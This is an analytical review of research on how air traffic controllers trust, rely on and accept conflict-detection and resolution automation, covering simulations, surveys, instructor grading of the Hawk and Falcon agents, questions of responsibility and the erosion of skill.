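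The opposite can happen when people have other work to do. In a flight simulation by Dixon and colleagues, which Rein and colleagues include in their analysis, students performed more than two standard deviations worse with an aid that gave many false alarms than with no aid. An equally accurate aid that missed events had mixed effects. The first aid gave a false alarm in 80% of the cases where nothing was wrong, so the students may have had good reason to find it intolerable.

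Rovira and Parasuraman also found that when the aid was imperfect, controllers were more confident about working without it. This fits Lee and Moray's theory about trust and self-confidence. An aid's errors could reduce reliance both by lowering trust and by making controllers feel they can do better alone.

Those experiments were about detecting conflicts. There is less evidence about imperfect resolution advisories. Woroch and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Trapsilawati and colleagues as one of the few to compare levels of reliability in a tool that gives recommendations. Even the "unreliable" version resolved the conflict without creating a new one 80% of the time. People performed best with the reliable version, but did better with the unreliable one than with no aid.

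Controllers who rejected every advisory because one in five fails would therefore have been under-using the aid in that experiment. This does not mean that controllers should accept an 80% reliable aid in live traffic, because the benefit depends on their catching most of the failures, and a simulator does not show how well they would do that over months of work.

Telling people an aid's exact reliability may not help them use it well. Woroch and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiegmann in which some participants agreed with an aid about as often as it was supposed to be right. If each question has two possible answers and the aid is right 80% of the time, someone who agrees at random with 80% of its answers will be right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while someone who accepts every answer will be right 80% of the time. Rejecting some answers improves on 80% only if the person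 can recognise the aid's errors, and knowing the percentage does not help them do that.

People can adjust their reliance through experience. In Woroch and colleagues' route-choice experiment, 16 volunteers rated how much they had relied on the tool on a scale from 1 to 10. The average was 6.48 when the tool usually recommended the best route and 4.11 when it never did. The adjustment was larger among those who had learned when the tool would be reliable. After each scenario, the volunteers all saw how good the recommendations had been, feedback that controllers rarely get.

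### Less trust in heavy traffic

In an FAA simulation, controllers' trust in a conflict-prediction tool changed although the software stayed the same. Ben Willems and Michele Heiney describe it in FAA's *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment* (2002). Sixteen certified controllers worked in pairs, taking turns as radar controller and assistant, in lighter and heavier traffic. They had three levels of support:

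- **No automation:** paper strips with each flight's details.
- **Limited automation:** an electronic list that marked flights with predicted conflicts in red or yellow.
- **Full automation:** the list, a graphic display of the conflicts, and a function for testing a change of route or level before issuing it.

"Full automation" was still a low level of automation, because controllers made every decision. In the two conditions with the tool, they rated it from 1 to 10 on how predictably it behaved, how well it predicted the results of their plans, how well it could predict conflicts, and how much technical knowledge it incorporated.

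The FAA summary states that trust fell with heavier traffic and with less automation, but the data are weaker than this suggests. The four ratings together differed significantly between limited and full automation, but no single rating did after the researchers corrected for testing four of them. The effects of traffic were only trends. In lighter traffic, controllers tended to rate the tool as better at predicting conflicts and, with full automation, as more predictable.

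Willems and Heiney reason that the controllers' trust must have changed, because the tool's algorithms did not. They suggest that lighter traffic gave controllers more time to explore the tool. The controllers had never used it before the study and had only a few days of training and one day of practice.

Another explanation is that the tool produced more errors in heavy traffic even though its error rate was constant. Ten aircraft form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% of pairs, doubling the number of aircraft from 10 to 20 would roughly quadruple the number of false alerts, when controllers had the least time to check them. Lower trust would then be a reasonable response to the additional false alerts.

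Controllers also had a sensible reason to trust the limited version less. Its list did not show which aircraft were in conflict with each other, so they could not easily verify a warning. Their rating may reflect the display more than the predictions.

Heavier traffic may affect trust and reliance in opposite ways. The Shannon controllers accepted more advisories in busier scenarios, and the US Army aviators followed more prompts when they reported higher workload. None of these experiments measured both trust and reliance in the same controllers, so this is only a plausible interpretation.

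The FAA simulation also showed that using a tool can take attention away from the traffic. With more automation, controllers were less aware of the situation and reported a higher workload. The assistants looked more at the tool and less at the radar, and said afterwards that they had rarely helped their colleague in the usual ways. Inexperience probably explains part of this. But controllers would still have had a good reason to watch the radar instead of the new tool, however accurate it was.

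### Over-reliance and resuming manual control

Users get less practice in noticing an aid's failures when the aid does more of the work. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, tested this with 204 students at the University of Western Australia. Half used lower-degree automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude. These students decided which pairs were in conflict and resolved those conflicts themselves. The other half used higher-degree automation, which resolved conflicts without their approval by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

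Each student worked three half-hour scenarios with 30 conflicts in all. Both kinds of automation failed on the same six conflicts, which the students had to find and resolve themselves.

Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer than the other group to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. An aircraft flying at 480 knots covers 1.6 nautical miles in that time. The students resolved about as many of those conflicts as the other group, so they were slower to notice the failures but not significantly more likely to overlook them completely.

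They also trusted the automation much more, by almost one standard deviation, although it failed on the same conflicts. The higher-degree aid deserved more trust, however, so this difference is not necessarily overtrust. The lower-degree aid also highlighted the 18 near misses, so at most 24 of every 42 pairs it highlighted were really in conflict, and students had to work out which ones themselves.

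The results do not support the explanation that the 12-second delay occurred because students who trusted the automation stopped checking. Students who trusted the automation more than others did were not slower to respond. When a student's trust rose one point above their own average on the ten-point scale, the odds that they would resolve the next missed conflict were 1.36 times higher. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that rising trust may reflect a better sense of when the automation would fail.

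In an earlier experiment by the same group, by contrast, students whose trust rose were slower to step in, particularly if they already trusted the automation more than most. That result came from 102 students using the higher degree of automation. The 2025 experiment repeated the condition with another 102 students and found no such effect. The result failed to replicate even though these samples are far larger than those in most research on controllers, so a single small experiment about trust is weak evidence.

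Workload was a clearer predictor. For each point by which a student's workload exceeded their own average, the odds of resolving a missed conflict were 1.75 times lower. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. An overloaded controller may therefore struggle to resolve a conflict that the automation has failed to resolve, even if their trust is well calibrated.

The students had about an hour of training and practice, and the failures were much more frequent than anyone would accept in live traffic. If automation failed once a month instead of twice in half an hour, controllers would have less reason to expect a failure and might take longer to notice one. Professional controllers in a Toulouse simulator faced an especially misleading kind of failure, in which a tool marked conflicts as managed but did not resolve them. That experiment, reported in *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope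 Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026), measured performance and brain activity, not trust or reliance.

### When automation performs better

Controllers' doubts are harder to justify where automation clearly outperforms them. In *Analysis of human and automated separation assurance at varying traffic levels*, Homola (2008) compared controllers with an algorithm that Heinz Erzberger designed at NASA. The algorithm lists possible manoeuvres in order of priority and works out a path for the first. If the aircraft cannot fly that path, or the path would create another conflict, the algorithm tries the next manoeuvre.

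Controllers in the simulation resolved conflicts by hand, resolved them with the algorithm's help, or left them entirely to the algorithm. Traffic was at the normal level of the time, or two or three times that level. Automation improved safety and efficiency, particularly in the heavier traffic, and reduced workload. The controllers rated its solutions as generally acceptable.

If the same were true in live operations, a controller who insisted on resolving every conflict by hand in triple the normal traffic would be under-using the algorithm. The case for using it is weaker in normal traffic, where there was less to gain. In the FAA simulation, controllers tended to trust their tool least in heavy traffic, which is when Homola found that automation helped most. This contrast is awkward for designers, but the tools were different, so it does not show that the FAA's controllers were wrong.

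### How instructors graded Hawk and Falcon

Separation and delay are only part of good controlling. Carvell and colleagues had instructors assess Hawk and Falcon, the two agents that UK controllers had also watched and criticised, on final exercises from the NATS basic course. The agents' developers could use the course's practice exercises but not the final ones. Each agent controlled three 30-minute exercises, and instructors wrote a report on each exercise. A certified assessor then used the reports to decide whether the agent was satisfactory in four areas. The test did not cover communication or human factors.

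| Agent and date of test | Areas graded satisfactory | Areas graded unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

A student has to be satisfactory in every area to pass, so both agents failed. According to the assessor's comments on safety, though, neither agent let aircraft lose separation. Hawk failed because it gave one unsafe instruction and did not ensure separation on six occasions, a rate of about one fault every 13 minutes.

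Ensuring separation means giving instructions that remain safe even if something goes wrong. Suppose aircraft C has to climb past aircraft D, which is 3,000 feet above it, and the two will be within 5 miles of each other in two and a half minutes. C needs to climb 4,000 feet to be safely above D. At 2,000 feet a minute this takes two minutes, so a computer could predict that the climb is safe. But if C climbs at only 1,500 feet a minute, it will be 10 seconds late. A controller trained at NATS would first clear C to a level 1,000 feet below D and let it climb further once the two had passed each other.

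The margin for error in this standard is useful for software too, even though a computer does not get distracted as people do and can recalculate every few seconds to correct a slow climb. Recalculation does not help if the pilot is slow to respond or does not hear the next instruction. The standard also protects against changes in the weather, which affect the aircraft regardless of who is controlling it.

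The instructors knew they were assessing software, so bias against machines could have influenced their grades. In a separate test, at least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. They agreed about as well on the agents as on the trainees, which is somewhat reassuring. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59, which is moderate, although Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong. Even strong agreement would not rule out a bias that all the instructors shared.

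The grades support the controllers who felt the agents did not control traffic well. An evaluation that counted only losses of separation would have made their doubts look irrational. However, the agents were controlling traffic alone, so the grades do not show that controllers should reject most of Hawk's solutions. If Hawk proposed advisories instead, a controller could reject the seven faulty ones and accept the rest.

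The grades also changed quickly. In January 2025, three aircraft under Hawk's control failed to reach the level agreed with the next sector. Its developers used the assessor's comments to make it identify conflicts and position aircraft earlier, and by August every aircraft reached its agreed level. A controller who judged Hawk only on its January performance would, by August, have been too sceptical about its planning and coordination, but still right to worry about its safety.

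## Responsibility, authority and the loss of skill

Even if an aid met the safety standard that Hawk and Falcon missed, some controllers would probably still object to it making their decisions. Surveys in Europe and Australia suggest that controllers accept tools that help with a decision more readily than tools that make it for them. Some object partly because they answer for separation even when software proposes the solution. They also worry about losing the skill they would need if the software failed.

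### The tipping point

In *Automation acceptance in air traffic management*, Bekier looked for the level of automation at which controllers start to resist. In the first of three experiments, an online survey, controllers considered two invented decision-making tools. Their acceptance dropped at what Bekier calls the tipping point, where the tool took the decision away from them. On the National Research Council's ten-level scale, this is roughly the step from level 5, where the software turns aircraft B if the controller approves, to level 6, where it turns B unless the controller objects in time.

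Traditional predictors such as trust and job satisfaction explained only 4 to 7% of the variance in controllers' willingness to accept the tools. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.20 to 0.26, so knowing how much a controller trusts automation would barely help predict that willingness. But the controllers were judging hypothetical tools, and trust built by working with a real aid might matter more.

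Bekier's third experiment found the same tipping point among people who were not controllers. They had no licence or reputation to protect, so professional responsibility and the wish to protect professional authority can be at most part of the explanation. People may dislike losing a decision that was theirs to make.

Experience with automation can change how much of it people will accept. In *Altering user' acceptance of automation through prior automation exposure*, 40 people trained on a computer-based air traffic control program and then completed one exercise with automation and one without. After using the automation, they were less willing to accept high levels of it. This casts doubt on the expectation that controllers will accept a system once they get used to it, although a single exercise is very little experience and a better tool might have had the opposite effect.

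Langford, Kille and colleagues (2022) surveyed current and former Australian controllers, who were more likely to accept tools that assisted them than tools that replaced their decisions and authority. Westin reviewed earlier studies from several fields and found that both acceptance and performance fall as automation gains authority. If people do perform worse with such automation, controllers may be right to resist it.

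### What controllers like about the job

Since trust and job satisfaction explained so little, Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, looked for other reasons. They spent about half an hour interviewing each of 20 controllers from one European organisation, who averaged 15 years' experience.

The controllers gave 39 answers about what motivated them most. Nine were "radar work", nine were "challenge" and six were detecting and resolving conflicts. Of the 24 answers about the worst part of the job, nine were "no traffic". An aid that resolves conflicts would therefore take over work that many controllers enjoy and could leave them with more of the idle time they dislike.

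Bekier and colleagues conclude that controllers want automation to remove boring, standardised tasks. The interviews support this only indirectly, because none of the six questions covered which tasks to automate, and only two of the 24 complaints were about monotonous work.

When the controllers were asked what they would insist on in a new tool, 27 of the 51 features they listed concerned ease of use and 13 concerned quality, which included reliability and accuracy. A controller could therefore reject an accurate aid because it is awkward to operate. In Bekier's third experiment, however, ease of use, usefulness and quality were poor predictors of acceptance among people who were not controllers.

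All 20 controllers also said that automation could not do the core of their job better than a human, but Bekier and colleagues acknowledge that the question was leading. People can be biased when they compare themselves with a machine. Westin describes an experiment by Fuld and colleagues in which operators watched disguised replays of their own work. The operators were more likely to blame the automation than themselves for faults, although all the errors were their own.

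### The survey of 113 Swedish controllers

Svensson and Rönnberg, in *Expected teamwork attributes between human operator and automation in air traffic control*, report a survey of 113 working controllers in Sweden. The controllers worked in area, approach and tower control and averaged 21 years' experience. Of the 113, 91 were 40 or older. They all rated statements about working with automation from 1 ("very much disagree") to 5 ("very much agree").

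Controllers agreed most strongly that they should be able to trust the automation and to take control from it whenever they wanted. They rated both significantly higher than either being able to delegate to it whenever they wanted or knowing the reasons for its suggestions and decisions.

Svensson and Rönnberg also conclude that controllers cared more about knowing the reasons than about delegating, but the difference was not statistically significant. The controllers gave trust a high rating, but the statement they rated was "I should be able to trust the automation". Few people would disagree with that about their tools, so the rating does not mean that these controllers trusted automation.

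The controllers wanted automation to give them suggestions to choose from. They agreed significantly less that it should make decisions without them or take control from them. In their written answers, they seemed comfortable with software carrying out an action as long as they had accepted it first, so their limit was about the same as Bekier's tipping point. They disagreed about supervising automation. One wrote "I will not become a monitor over the system", and another "Just let me monitor".

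*User Experiences and Expectations Towards Automation and Safety in Air Traffic Control* (Svensson and Peukert, 2022) reports other answers from the same survey, as well as findings from nine workshops with 35 controllers. Survey respondents expected future systems to increase automation and workload but reduce safety and situational awareness. Relative to the spread of the answers, the expected fall in awareness was about three times the expected rise in workload.

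These are the controllers' predictions, and they may be wrong. Several controllers wanted software to handle the routine clearance that every inbound aircraft needs. But the controllers feared becoming a backup for the automation, and many in the workshops said that it already often failed them. One said, "It seems to work, but in reality, we make it work".

### Whether stated attitudes predict use

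Controllers' behaviour in simulators can differ greatly from their survey answers. The six Maastricht controllers who had a choice delegated an average of 81% of their flights, well beyond the tipping point. Westin and colleagues report that the experienced Swedish controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories but still rated those labelled as automated about 11 points riskier, on a 100-point scale, than identical ones labelled as human.

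Research on other kinds of automation also suggests that attitudes are a poor guide to reliance. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both trust in automation and dependence on it, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. Slides published by the US National Academies suggest this is partly because people ignore automation they trust if they enjoy doing the task themselves, and use automation they distrust if their workload is high or their employer insists. Bekier's interviews suggest that many controllers enjoy conflict resolution.

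Controllers can also use a tool often while rejecting its main function. Westin gives the example of URET, a US conflict-detection tool. Controllers felt that its warnings often came after they had already spotted the conflict, so they used it mainly to replace paper flight strips and amend routes. A record of how often they used URET would have suggested that it was succeeding at conflict detection.

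However, no controller at Maastricht risked a collision or an investigation by delegating a simulated flight. Survey respondents are more likely to have such consequences in mind, but they must guess how they would react to a system they have never used. Surveys therefore probably predict whether controllers will oppose a planned system better than they predict how much controllers will use it once they have it.

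### Support that stepped in by itself

IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, tested an aid at Delft that chose when to help. It worked like this:

1. After each instruction, the software counted the pairs of aircraft that were on course to lose separation soon, with five minutes as the typical limit.
2. If the number had gone up, the software compared the instruction with four alternatives. For aircraft A and B, these would be turning either aircraft left or right.
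3. If the instruction had increased the number more than the best alternative would have, the software recorded a "self-complicating" decision.
4. After one, two or three such decisions, depending on the run, it offered advisories for the next 30 seconds. It also highlighted the aircraft involved in the new conflicts. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory.

The 18 participants were students and staff from Delft, not professional controllers, and the researchers left out two who performed much worse than the rest. Each participant worked the same 15 minutes of traffic four times, once with each setting and once without advisories. The researchers rotated the sector to disguise the repetition. The simulation ran at twice normal speed, with every aircraft at the same level.

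| Measure | Result when support came after one self-complicating decision | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New conflicts created by participants | Fewer than without advisories | Yes |
| Short-term conflict alerts | Fewer than without advisories | Yes |
| Heading instructions given to aircraft | Fewer than without advisories | Yes |
| Extra distance flown | Slightly less than without advisories | No |
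| Overall workload rating | No clear change | No |
| Frustration | Higher than when support came later | No |
| Acceptance rating | Slightly lower than when support came later | No |

The aid improved safety by some measures and reduced the number of instructions. According to the paper's summary, more support also increased frustration and lowered acceptance, but those differences are only trends. Participants accepted about 85% of the advisories overall.

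Participants often complained that the aid interfered with their plans. One said, "Sometimes I had another plan in my head". They often put two aircraft on conflicting courses on purpose, intending to turn one of them again later. The software could not detect this intention and counted the instruction as a mistake. Highlighting the new conflict did not help, because the participant already knew about it.

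This also makes the fall in new conflicts weaker evidence of improved safety. The traffic contained nine conflicts from the start. Participants with the earliest support created about eight more per run, whereas the software working alone created three. But deliberately creating a conflict and resolving it in good time is not necessarily unsafe. The drop in short-term alerts is better evidence, because these alerts appeared only when a loss of separation was about two minutes away. The single loss of separation happened after a participant rejected an advisory, but one case cannot show whether rejecting advice was generally a mistake.

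Participants gave fewer instructions with support, but they performed about as many actions as without it, counting the clicks needed to accept or reject advisories. This may be why their workload ratings did not improve.

An aid can therefore improve performance without being accepted. This one made the traffic safer, but participants also cared about carrying out their own plans, which the performance measures did not capture. IJtsma and colleagues suggest giving people better information and leaving the decisions to them. That is a reasonable response to the complaints, but the experiment did not compare an information display with the advisories, or test whether people would mind the same advisories less if they could choose when to receive them.

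### Who answers for a loss of separation

Svensson and Rönnberg note that responsibility in air traffic control rests with the human operator. If two aircraft come too close after a controller approves an advisory, the controller may therefore have to explain why they gave an instruction that someone else's software worked out. Controllers also learn professional duties in training. In the UK, for example, they are taught never to rely solely on tools.

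The legal position is less clear when software makes decisions. Hendrikse (2025), in *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance*, analysed legislation at several levels for a thesis in aviation law and found shortcomings at each. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, published version 2.0 of its artificial intelligence roadmap in 2023. Drogoul and Palanque (2024) explain that it separates "cooperation", in which people and AI have distinct goals, from "collaboration", in which they share a goal. This distinction describes how they divide the work but does not address who is to blame when it goes wrong.

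Drogoul and Palanque add that regulators are defining safeguards to keep AI out of use until developers have shown that it is robust enough. Such approval should reassure controllers about a tool in general, but it cannot establish whether a particular turn is right for aircraft B, which is the decision they would have to defend.

Responsibility can give controllers a reason to refuse advice even from an aid that resolves conflicts more safely than they do. Suppose a controller's own solutions lead to a serious incident once in 10,000 conflicts, and the aid's solutions once in 20,000. Accepting the aid's solutions would halve the risk of a serious incident. But the controller might expect to suffer three times as much after accepting a bad advisory as after making their own mistake, because accepting the advisory would be harder to justify. The expected harm to themselves would then be 50%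 higher with the aid (3 ÷ 20,000 compared with 1 ÷ 10,000).

Responsibility can cause over-reliance as well as under-use, depending on which mistake controllers expect to be punished for. If an employer excused controllers who followed an approved aid but disciplined those who overrode it and turned out to be wrong, controllers would have a reason to accept advice they doubted. Logging every rejected advisory would make this worse. In a survey for the same thesis, Hendrikse found that controllers follow operational procedures regardless of accuracy, so a rule requiring them to use an aid might well outweigh their own judgement.

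Checking each advisory protects the controller but takes time. According to Svensson and Peukert, Swedish controllers often double-check information from their systems, which adds to their workload, and they fear that future automation will bring the same problem. An aid that is quick to check may therefore be more useful to a responsible controller than a slightly more accurate one that is slow to check.

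Delegation makes the problem harder because the controller may have to answer for a flight they are no longer watching. This helps explain why the Swedish controllers put so much weight on being able to take control at any time. Immanuel Barshi, writing in Eurocontrol's magazine *HindSight* in 2024, points out that supervising automation requires being ready to intervene if it fails. But a controller who has lost track of the traffic, or has not resolved a conflict for weeks, may be unable to intervene even with the authority to do so.

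### Keeping skills

Borst and colleagues describe a fear within aviation that smarter support systems could erode controllers' hands-on skills and expertise. Procter and Rouncefield cite several studies that warn of this risk if controllers only supervise software. To show how much practice matters, they point to a UK requirement that controllers control traffic for at least 14 hours a month to keep their validation, their permission to work a particular sector.

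A minimum number of hours guarantees less practice once software does part of the work. Suppose a controller normally resolves eight conflicts an hour, or 112 in 14 hours. If an aid resolved 95% of them, the controller would resolve only five or six in the same time. Those would probably be the most difficult, so the controller would face hard cases with little practice. Requiring a minimum number of conflicts resolved by hand would protect this skill more directly than requiring a minimum number of hours.

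A controller might also reject good advisories to stay in practice. This is under-use if each conflict is judged separately, because the aid's solution would have been better, but it may be sensible over a year if it keeps the controller able to cope when the aid fails. None of the experiments on acceptance lasted long enough to measure this benefit, so researchers could mistake a useful habit for an error.

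Procter and Rouncefield suggest that rotating roles, continued hands-on controlling, and training in the software's methods and limits may help, but they do not report testing any of these remedies. Hands-on work is the most obvious way to preserve a skill, but it reduces the savings from automation because the controller does work that the software could have done. Training in how the software works could help a controller notice that the aid has failed, but it may not help them resolve the conflict.

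Another option is adaptable automation, which lets controllers choose how much to automate, so they could keep practising. Aviation Today's *How increasing levels of automation impact air traffic controllers* (2022) covers research by Michèle Rieth, who used interviews, workshops and an online survey. She found that controllers need to feel competent, have control over decisions at work, and feel connected to colleagues. Automation that makes the decisions threatens the first two needs. The Delft aid was not adaptable in this sense, because the software chose when to step in.

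Adaptable automation would probably be more acceptable to controllers, but it might not preserve their skills. Delegating flights one at a time lets controllers keep practising on the others, yet the Maastricht controllers who could choose had manual control for only 23% of total flight time. Controllers who are free to delegate might hand over the work they most need to practise. To find out, researchers could test controllers without the aid before they start using it and after several months of use, and compare them with colleagues who kept working by hand.
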